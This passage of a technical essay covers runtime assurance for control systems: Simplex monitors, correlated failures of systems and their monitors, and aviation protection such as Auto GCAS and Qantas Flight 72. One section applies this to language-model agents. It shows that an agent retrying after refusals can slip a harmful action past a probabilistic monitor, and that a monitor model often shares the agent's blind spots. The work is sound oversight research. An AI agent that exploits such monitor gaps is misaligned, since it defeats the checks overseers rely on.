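The function *f* models the physics, and it has to match the real system, as the car with weak brakes shows. One remedy is to allow for a range of outcomes and let a command through only if every possible next state is recoverable. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots with small random disturbances, and the check took about 2 milliseconds. However, someone still has to choose how large a disturbance to allow for. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that measures uncertainty while the system runs and can trigger the switch to the baseline controller on its own. That controller is designed to tolerate some physical failures.

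The decision module also has to know the state *s*, and Phan and colleagues assume that it has access to the full state. If the car's sensors could be wrong by up to 1 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, it would have to switch at about 45.9 m instead of 42.8 m. A margin like this works only when engineers know how large the error can be, and it doesn't protect against a sensor that reports a completely false value, as some aircraft sensors have.

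*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory where a camera system tracked small cars, which sometimes collided because the system had their locations wrong. A Simplex redesign made the camera system report a confidence level for each location, so that other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain. The system then reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

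Sometimes the readings don't contain enough information for any monitor. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider two situations, one in which an action is safe and one in which it isn't. Let δ measure how well the monitor's readings distinguish them, from 0 if the readings follow the same pattern in both to 1 if they always differ. Wan and colleagues prove that

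miss rate + false alarm rate ≥ 1 − δ.

If δ is 0.2 and the monitor wrongly blocks the safe case 5% of the time, it must let the unsafe case through at least 75% of the time. Better software can't lower that limit, so the designers have to add a sensor, rule out the unsafe case in advance, or allow only actions that are safe in both cases.

**Timely switching.** If the example car's decision module misses one deadline and braking starts 0.1 s late, the car can hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s. Engineers can allow for a delay if they know its upper limit. Sha and colleagues proved such a limit for a system of three computers that monitor each other. When they detect that the one in charge has broken the rules, the system removes it from control within twice the longest interval between sensor readings. With readings every 0.1 s, that could take 0.2 s, and the car's switch would have to act at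 about 48.5 m.

The advanced controller must also be unable to prevent the switch. A program stuck in a loop could use up the processor time that the decision module needs, so Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety software higher priority. They also suggest keeping the advanced controller in its own area of memory. Wan and colleagues add that every command must pass through the check, because the proof does not cover an advanced controller with another route to the brakes.

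Finally, the baseline controller needs a safe fallback. A car can pull over and a drone can land. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so designers have it circle, and Hobbs and colleagues describe spacecraft that retreat to a safe orbit. These fallbacks may be safe only for a while. Mehmood and colleagues count circling forever as safe, though a real aircraft would run out of fuel. They say circling is meant to give people time to intervene.

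Phan and colleagues also simulated an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The pump's fallback is to switch off. The system can't remove insulin that the pump has already delivered, so the decision module must refuse a dose if blood sugar could later fall below the safe limit even with the pump off. The fallback protects only against low blood sugar. A patient who goes without insulin for long enough will be harmed by high blood sugar, which the paper's definition of a recoverable state doesn't cover.

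### What an AI agent could fall back on

A language-model agent lacks most of what the Simplex proof requires. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that systems built on large general-purpose models typically have no certified operating region and no verified fallback with exact conditions for switching to it. A company's servers and customers also have no equivalent of the braking-distance formula *v*²/(2*b*). *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting such methods to agents as an open question, because agents fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

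Designers can still put a separate check between the agent and its actions, but the check won't have the same guarantee. For example, the gate in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) handles changes that agents propose to cloud computing systems. It strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change is a mistake is probabilistic.

Agents often try again after a refusal, and each attempt gives a probabilistic check another chance to make a mistake. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a check wrongly approves 5% of harmful actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits ten different harmful actions has a 40% chance of getting at least one approved. With fifty, the chance is 92%. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anybody. Under the same assumptions, Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row would keep the chance to about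 14%. The exact check in the original Simplex avoids this problem because it never approves an unrecoverable command, however many the controller proposes.

An agent's obvious fallback is to stop and ask a person. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes this for an agent that helps manage the electric power systems of a vehicle fleet. When data are missing or conflict, the system takes no action, gives a short explanation and alerts a human. This works well if the agent hasn't started yet.

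Stopping halfway through a task can itself do harm. An agent moving a shop's customer database to a new server might have shut down the old server and copied half the records when the monitor blocks its next command. If the agent then does nothing, the shop can't take orders until somebody fixes it. Stopping would be safe before the shutdown or after the move, but not in between.

An agent's recoverable region would therefore be the states from which it can stop or go back without serious harm. Black-Box Simplex is probably the closest model, since it doesn't require anyone to work out the region in advance. Before each step, the agent would have to supply a plan for undoing it, and a simple program would test that plan on a copy of the system. In the database example, the agent couldn't shut down the old server until the program had confirmed that the server could be restarted with all its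 records. This check wouldn't depend on why the agent was moving the database.

This would protect only what the copy contains. The real server may change between the test and the action, and a successful test doesn't show that the user wanted the database moved. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues more generally that a single layer of checks can't cover an agent, because checking whether the agent fits the user's intentions and checking whether its actions are valid in the current environment become possible at different stages.

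Some actions, such as sending an email, have no undo plan, so the monitor has to judge each one correctly before it happens, as with the insulin pump's doses.

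## Probability arguments for a system and its monitor

A Simplex proof holds only if the decision module works correctly, and engineers can rarely be certain that it does. When either the monitored system or its monitor might contain faults, engineers have to estimate how often both will fail at once. Multiplying the two failure rates, the obvious method, usually underestimates this.

### Why multiplying failure rates goes wrong

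In safety engineering, a demand is an occasion on which a safety system has to act. Suppose a system and its monitor each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 demand in a million. But some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% are hard, and each component fails on a tenth of those and none of the rest.

| Demands | Share of all demands | System fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
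|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | never | never | never |
| Hard | 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| All | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The system and its monitor fail together a hundred times as often as multiplying their separate failure probabilities predicted, even though neither failure causes the other. A failure by the system is evidence that the demand is hard, which makes the monitor more likely to fail too.

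In general, let θ_A and θ_B be the chances that the system and the monitor fail on a particular demand. Then

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when demands that are hard for the system tend to be hard for the monitor too. If they tended to be easy for the monitor, the covariance would be negative, and the probability of both failing would be lower than the product of their separate failure probabilities.

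### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Some engineers relied on this assumption for N-version programming, in which several people each write the same program and the system takes a majority vote.

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

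Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If failures were independent, there would have been only about 127 such inputs, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

In one pair, a Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program that was right on 99.9% of all inputs failed on every one of those 323. A monitor that checked the Virginia program against the Irvine program would have had a wrong reference answer each time the Virginia program failed.

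About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the programming was casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small to allow real diversity. They also reported that identical faults had been rare in their own later experiment with six programs.

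In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, and that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their best evidence was a replication in which a NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. However, all these experiments used students and fairly small programs, so the size of the effect in professional software is less certain.

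Extra versions still helped. The average failure rate fell about seventeenfold, from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three voting together. If failures had been independent, it would have fallen several hundredfold.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

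### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might plausibly contain no design faults.

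Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask how likely the simple component is to contain any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. They call a component with no such fault "perfect". Let *p*_A be the probability that system A fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that monitor B is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. A perfect monitor never fails, so both can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
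2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and is the same for every demand. It therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this one, and the probability of that is still *p*_A.
4. So P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

The third step doesn't work for ordinary failure rates, because a demand on which the monitor fails is probably hard. We can't infer anything about a particular demand from knowing only that the monitor has a fault somewhere.

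Suppose the system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Both then fail on at most 1 demand in 10 million. The monitor's 1 in 1,000 chance means roughly that if engineers built many such monitors with the same care, one in a thousand would contain a critical fault. A monitor that failed on 1 demand in 1,000 would certainly be imperfect, so the theorem would give no reduction below the system's own failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

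Nobody knows *p*_A or *p*_B exactly. Multiplying estimates of them requires a further independence condition, that learning more about one wouldn't change the estimate of the other. This condition can easily fail. For example, if the system does badly in testing, assessors may suspect that the engineers misunderstood requirements that the monitor may also depend on.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability *C* that the two share a fault, and assuming that such a fault makes both fail every time:

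P(both fail) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, which is also the limit recommended for claims about shared faults in British civil nuclear systems. In the example, this raises the bound from 1 in 10 million to just over 1 in 100,000. Even certainty that the monitor was perfect would barely lower this bound. Engineers would then do better to look for what the two components share, such as a sensor.

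The theorem is useful only if the monitor could plausibly be perfect, which nobody would believe of 100,000 lines of code. A simple component such as Sha's bubble sort is a better candidate because engineers can prove it correct, although the specification or the proof tools could still be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. They also recommend the automatically generated monitors used in runtime verification. If testing reveals one failure, the component is not perfect and engineers have to replace it.

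Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" second component in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

### When the monitor acts without cause

Littlewood and Rushby give faults that cause false alarms their own probability of imperfection. For a monitor watching an aircraft system, they show that

rate of needless interventions ≤ *M* + *F* × *q*.

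Here *q* is the probability that the monitor has such a fault, *F* is how often it would intervene needlessly if it did, and *M* covers shared parts such as sensors.

They then weigh misses and needless interventions by their consequences. A miss can happen only when the watched system fails, which is rare, whereas a needless intervention can happen at any time. If a needless intervention would be dangerous, the monitor may need a *q* as low as 1 in a million, unless testing shows that *F* is small too. If it would only prompt the pilots to check the fuel system, a much weaker claim about the monitor is enough.

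Their example of a harmful intervention is American Airlines Flight 903, in 1997. The pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor received roll rates above 40 degrees per second. The rates were real, but the monitor's designers had considered such rates implausible, so it treated them as a data fault and triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the main instruments.

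The monitor had followed its rule exactly. For this reason, Littlewood and Rushby don't require a perfect monitor to have a well-chosen rule. A rule may suit only some situations, so engineers have to estimate how often it will be wrong.

### Language models that share mistakes

A language model cannot be considered possibly perfect, because it will certainly miss some harmful action. *p*_B is therefore 1, so the bound is *p*_A and the theorem guarantees no benefit from the monitor. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls it a reasonable design choice to keep machine learning out of a monitor's checks, because machine learning could make their behaviour unverifiable.

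A fallible monitor can still help a lot, but the benefit depends on how often it misses the harmful actions of the particular agent it monitors. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and the monitor misses 10% of the harmful cases in a test set. If it misses the same share of the agent's harmful actions, one in 100,000 actions will be harmful and missed. If the two models have similar blind spots and the monitor misses 60% of the agent's harmful actions, the figure is about one in 17,000.

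The third step of the proof also assumes that the monitored system doesn't react to the monitor. An agent that keeps trying after each refusal is more likely to do harm if the monitor has a gap, so its failures depend on the monitor's faults.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

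CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

CAPA is 0 for models that agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 for models that agree completely. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance they would give the same answer about 65% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is about 0.28. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

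Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen the effect. Two models of similar size from different developers had a CAPA score of 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after. A score of 0.17 is far from complete agreement, so a second model can still catch many of the first one's mistakes.

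They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for the graded models' accuracy weakened the relationship but did not eliminate it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

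In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a simpler measure. Among 71 models, when two both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Accurate models again shared more errors. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 to 7 percentage points in their two multiple-choice datasets, so using a monitor from another company may not help much.

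Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for that by estimating chance agreement from the wrong answers that other models choose. The test format can also contribute. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) traced the largest shared pattern among 24 models, beyond overall skill, to a preference for certain answer letters, which depended mainly on one small model. Still, as Knight and Leveson pointed out for programs, when a system and its monitor fail on the same input, the failure matters in operation whatever its cause.

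Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases, and models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families.

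Evidence that models favour their own work is more mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text over that of other models. It also cites a study of 20 judge models in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

The way a model is asked to check its work may matter more. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code patches and then rated whether they were correct. When a model saw its patch in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated good patches from bad with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response. Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. With patches by another model, the AUC stayed at 0.99 in all three formats, so a developer who tested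 the monitor on a fixed set of such patches would have missed the problem. Giving the monitor each action in a new conversation is an easy fix.

Making two models' errors less alike is harder. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tried to do this by having models write formal program specifications in two deliberately different languages. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share that were wrong in the same way fell from 25% to 22% on one benchmark and from 10% to 6% on another.

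## Flight tests and service records of aircraft protection

Proofs and failure-rate estimates rest on assumptions about sensors, physics and hidden faults. We can check some of these assumptions against aviation records, because simple software has been overruling pilots for decades in tests and ordinary service. The results are encouraging, but the published figures cover saves much more thoroughly than misses or false alarms.

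### Limits on what a pilot can command

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. One limit is the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Another is the load on the structure, which pilots measure in multiples of gravity (g). Envelope protection keeps the aircraft inside such limits, with a margin. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, so the software can change a command before it reaches them.

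If the pilot of an Airbus A320 pulls the sidestick all the way back, the aircraft's computers raise the nose only as far as the largest angle of attack they allow and ignore the rest of the command. On an unprotected aircraft, the same command could stall the wing. This protection is closer to a control barrier filter than to a Simplex switch.

The A320 was the first airliner with full envelope protection. Its pilots can't override the limits by force, but they can exceed them by selecting a different set of control laws. The Boeing 777 also has limits, which its pilots can exceed by using enough force on the controls.

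Airbus argues that a firm limit lets pilots react faster. If an airliner can safely take 2.5 g, a pilot trying to avoid another aircraft would normally approach that limit cautiously, and very few airline pilots have ever felt 2.5 g. With a firm limit, the pilot can move the stick all the way and immediately get the strongest maneuver the aircraft can safely make. When an A320 landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds had disabled both engines, its stall protection was active for the last 150 feet, so the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall.

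Advocates of softer limits usually cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell into a near-vertical dive off San Francisco in 1985. The crew pulled an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, which damaged the tail but saved the aircraft with about 10,000 feet of altitude left. A firm limit would have prevented that pull. Airbus replied that an A320's protection would have kept it level after the engine trouble that started the dive.

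That reply works only if the aircraft starts inside the envelope and the software is working properly. It doesn't apply if something else has thrown the aircraft outside its limits, or if its sensors are faulty. A firm limit stops a panicking pilot from overriding a correct intervention, but it also stops a competent pilot from overriding a mistaken one, which a soft limit would allow. Choosing between them means judging whether pilots or software will be wrong more often near the limit.

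### How the ground-collision system decides

Auto GCAS, which rescued the unconscious student over Arizona, has full control of the F-16 during a recovery, but the pilot can interrupt it. NASA's project manager, Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, described the system in 2009 as a cycle that goes roughly as follows:

1. The software predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now. The path includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb, and it depends on the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.
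2. It collects ground heights from a stored digital map, over an area around the predicted path, and keeps only the highest point at each distance.
3. It compares the path with this profile, allowing for errors in both.
4. If waiting any longer would bring the path into the terrain, it checks that its own data are sound and starts the recovery.
5. Once the aircraft is climbing safely, it returns control to the pilot.

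Keeping only the highest points reduces the landscape to a single line, which makes the comparison easy. But the software then treats a peak off to one side as if it were straight ahead, which can cause a false alarm.

Simplex calls for a proof that the fallback will work. The designers of Auto GCAS instead relied on a detailed simulation of the aircraft and its autopilot, which they then checked in flight.

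### Why it waits until the last moment

Collision prevention is Auto GCAS's third priority, behind doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. According to Hobbs and colleagues, "do no harm" means that Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, or if the jet is refuelling in the air, flying too slowly or flying at too high an angle of attack. A pilot who passed out in one of those situations could hit the ground even with Auto GCAS switched on. The designers accepted this risk because a sudden 5 g pull beside a tanker, for example, could kill people who were in no danger.

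They also had to consider that pilots can switch the system off. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that their trust depended most on the absence of false alarms. Pilots would probably often switch off a system that kept interrupting attack runs, even if it prevented every collision.

To find out when a takeover would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards the ground in various conditions and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. This gave the latest moment at which a takeover would still be a nuisance. Auto GCAS has to act between that moment and the last one at which the hardest possible pull would clear the ground, an interval Lyons and colleagues call the "nuisance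 budget".

Previous efforts had defined nuisances by height above the ground, which doesn't work well. Suppose a jet is diving at 800 feet per second (about 545 mph) and recovers with a steady 5 g pull. Ignoring the time it takes to roll and build up the pull, the figures for a steep and a shallow dive are approximately:

| Dive angle | Descent per second | Height lost in the pull | Time to spare at 1,250 feet | Height with 1.5 seconds to spare |
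|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 400 feet | 670 feet | 1.5 seconds | 1,270 feet |
| 10° | 140 feet | 75 feet | 8.5 seconds | 280 feet |

A rule that acted at 1,250 feet would be about right for the steep dive. In the shallow dive, it would take control 8.5 seconds earlier than necessary, when the pilot might just be lining up a target. A rule that acted with 1.5 seconds to spare would suit both dives.

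Waiting until a fighter is a second or two from being unable to recover reduces false alarms, because an alert pilot will almost always have pulled up by then. Pilots who haven't are mostly unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. Real emergencies are rare among all dives toward the ground but much more common among those that get that close. A monitor that acts only at that point doesn't need information about the pilot's state of mind.

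*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea. A recovery counts as nuisance-free only if at least one control reaches its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. If none does, the system could have started the recovery later.

A warning must come earlier, because the pilot needs time to notice it and react. An unconscious pilot can't respond to it at all. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) puts the average blackout from high g at 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. The jet in the steep dive described above would descend 10,800 feet in those 27 seconds.

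Errors matter more when the software acts late. If the map is wrong or the jet is heavier than the software assumes, the margin for error may be only a second or so.

### Flying at a mountain on purpose

Testing such a system means repeatedly aiming an aircraft at the ground. The engineers measured the danger of each run by its "available reaction time", which is how long the recovery could be delayed and still succeed. Under the plan Skoog describes, they simulated every run first, then flew it with at least 4 seconds available. For runs that imitated real accidents, they reduced this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. Ground staff watched the altitude, speed and dive angle and could call for an abort. The planned tests ranged from 200 knots to the jet's top speed and included vertical dives and inverted flight.

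Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reported 103 flights totaling more than 141 hours. The last flight checked for false alarms at low level over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. The system didn't intervene, though an engineer on board could see the jet kicking up dirt from the desert floor. Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic recoveries "without a single failure".

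Those recoveries weren't a random sample of real emergencies, because engineers had simulated the runs in advance and the crews were awake and ready to intervene. If they had been, a perfect record would imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.2%. The tests are strong evidence that the autopilot flies the recovery as predicted, but weaker evidence about situations nobody thought to include. The software also changed after the tests. Edwards Air Force Base reported minor adjustments since 2010 to the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers, intended to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisances.

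The US Navy and Marine Corps recently tested a similar system on older F/A-18 Hornets. It warns the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes 64 flights between 2023 and 2025. Half tested how the system responded to different dives, 16 checked only for false alarms over desert and mountains, and the last 16 tested everything together. The teams found minor anomalies, none of which required a design change. Because these Hornets have manual throttles, the system can level the wings and pull up but can't adjust the engines.

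### Counting the saves

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014. The most recent count comes from Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, but it may be older. Each source counts one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one jet had two people on board.

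Counting saves takes judgement, because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the system. The F-22 fighter has a simpler version of Auto GCAS, designed to keep the jet above a minimum altitude set by the pilot. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* found that the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with three saves, while Lockheed Martin counted one. Both included a 2020 incident over Alaska, in which the software took over from a disoriented pilot whose jet was upside down and descending at about 600 mph. They disagreed about a 2016 flight over the Gulf of Mexico, in which the system only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot hadn't realised how low the jet was and would probably have kept descending.

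The F-16 saves are broadly in line with expectations. Airman Magazine reported an Air Force prediction, based on past accident rates, that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. However, some of the saves could be from dives that wouldn't have happened without the system, since Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively.

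The number of saves is also weak evidence of the miss rate. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of ground collision in the historical record. A system that prevented only 90% would still have about a 28% chance of succeeding in 12 emergencies out of 12, so even a perfect service record couldn't show that Auto GCAS had met its target. Calculating the miss rate would also require the number of equipped jets that hit the ground with the system switched on. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at AFRL, told the laboratory's news service that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the main group of equipped F-16s, but this is an informed opinion rather than a measured rate.

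An accident study that didn't account for hours flown had already delayed the programme once. According to Airman Magazine, the Air Force halted work on an earlier version of Auto GCAS after the study. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found the omission when he reviewed the study in 2003. When he added the hours, it became clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who were incapacitated or reacted too late, rather than from combat or mechanical failure.

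False alarms in service are even harder to measure, because the tallies from AFRL and Lockheed Martin cover only saves. A pilot from a US Air Force test squadron told the aviation website Fighter Sweep that he recalled three nuisance recoveries in 1,000 hours of flying. At that rate, 600 F-16s each flying 200 hours a year would have about 360 nuisance recoveries annually, compared with roughly one save, so fewer than 1 in 300 recoveries would be real. The actual proportion may well be higher, because test squadrons fly unusually demanding missions. But even 1 in 300 might be acceptable, since nuisance recoveries usually last a few seconds and pilots can cancel them. Another test pilot told the site that they were few and easy to cancel.

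Auto GCAS is designed to prevent only collisions with the ground. AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions, which a map of the ground can't help prevent. The laboratory has tested software that avoids both kinds of collision, but it needs a fast, encrypted data link between aircraft, and AFRL said that no suitable one was available for service. Other crashes have nothing to do with collision avoidance. In 2023, an F-16 crashed in South Korea after partly losing electrical power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). The F-16's overall crash rate includes such accidents, which aren't failures of Auto GCAS, so it is a poor measure of how well the monitor works.

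### From research project to standard

During the 2010s, the Air Force also paid for research on monitors for software that nobody could certify, rather than for a human pilot. A poster by the engineering firm Barron Associates describes a three-year project that started from Simplex and added several possible recovery controllers. The project's premise was that existing methods couldn't certify highly complex autonomous systems, but that engineers could treat the whole system as certified if they certified its monitor and recovery controllers.

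ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned this approach into a standard practice called F3269. The 2017 version covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The practice describes essentially the parts of a Simplex system, with one or more recovery functions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls the two versions the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. The paper describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about the neural networks themselves.

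To make an aircraft legal to fly, a manufacturer that follows a standard practice must still show a regulator that the monitor works, that the recovery is safe, and that together they cover the hazards the complex function could create.

Regulators have cautiously accepted the idea for machine-learned functions. In non-binding guidance from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency treated monitoring a learned component's output, with a conventional backup ready to take over, as one way to deal with uncertainty that remains after training and testing. The agency still expected developers who used a monitor to provide evidence about the training data and the learning process. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration favoured introducing AI step by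 step and distinguished models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Fixed models suit this kind of approval better because they don't change after engineers test them.

Experimental aircraft have gone further. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research jet. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a neural network flying under three monitors. One program checks angle of attack, sideslip and speed. A second program keeps the aircraft away from collisions and inside a permitted area, and a human safety pilot backs it up. The second program has to act before the other two monitors do, or they will interrupt flights it could have handled.

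## Accident reports on aircraft protection

The Auto GCAS records mostly cover cases where protective software saved an aircraft. Accident investigators have also studied flights on which automatic software endangered a working aircraft. With flight recordings and the manufacturer's help, they can often reconstruct a failure in great detail.

Accident reports can establish a causal chain. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) counts something as a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less serious. Several factors can pass that test for the same accident. But a report on one accident can't show how often the protection software fails, because investigators start with a flight that went wrong and don't examine the many on which the same software worked or interfered harmlessly.

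### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet on a flight from Singapore to Perth. Three units each supplied the flight control computers with its speed, angle of attack and other data. At 12:40 local time, one of them began mixing brief false values, or spikes, with correct ones and marking them all as valid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) thinks the unit was probably attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another, but it never found what triggered the fault.

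Airbus's flight computers checked their angle-of-attack data by comparing the three readings 25 times a second, whereas Simplex proofs simply assume that a system's true state is available to its computers.

A common way to handle three readings is to use the middle one, so that a single wild value has no effect. Airbus avoided this for angle of attack because two of the three sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong by a similar amount and outvote a correct sensor on the left. The computers instead averaged sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, and applied three rules:

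- If either reading was too far from the middle one, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If a reading stayed too far away for more than a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds ended, they used the current average once without first comparing it with the third sensor.

These rules dealt with a lasting error, which the second rule caught, and with a single short spike, which was over before the computers took a new average. They failed if there were two short spikes and the second was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first dive with these values:

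| Time | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
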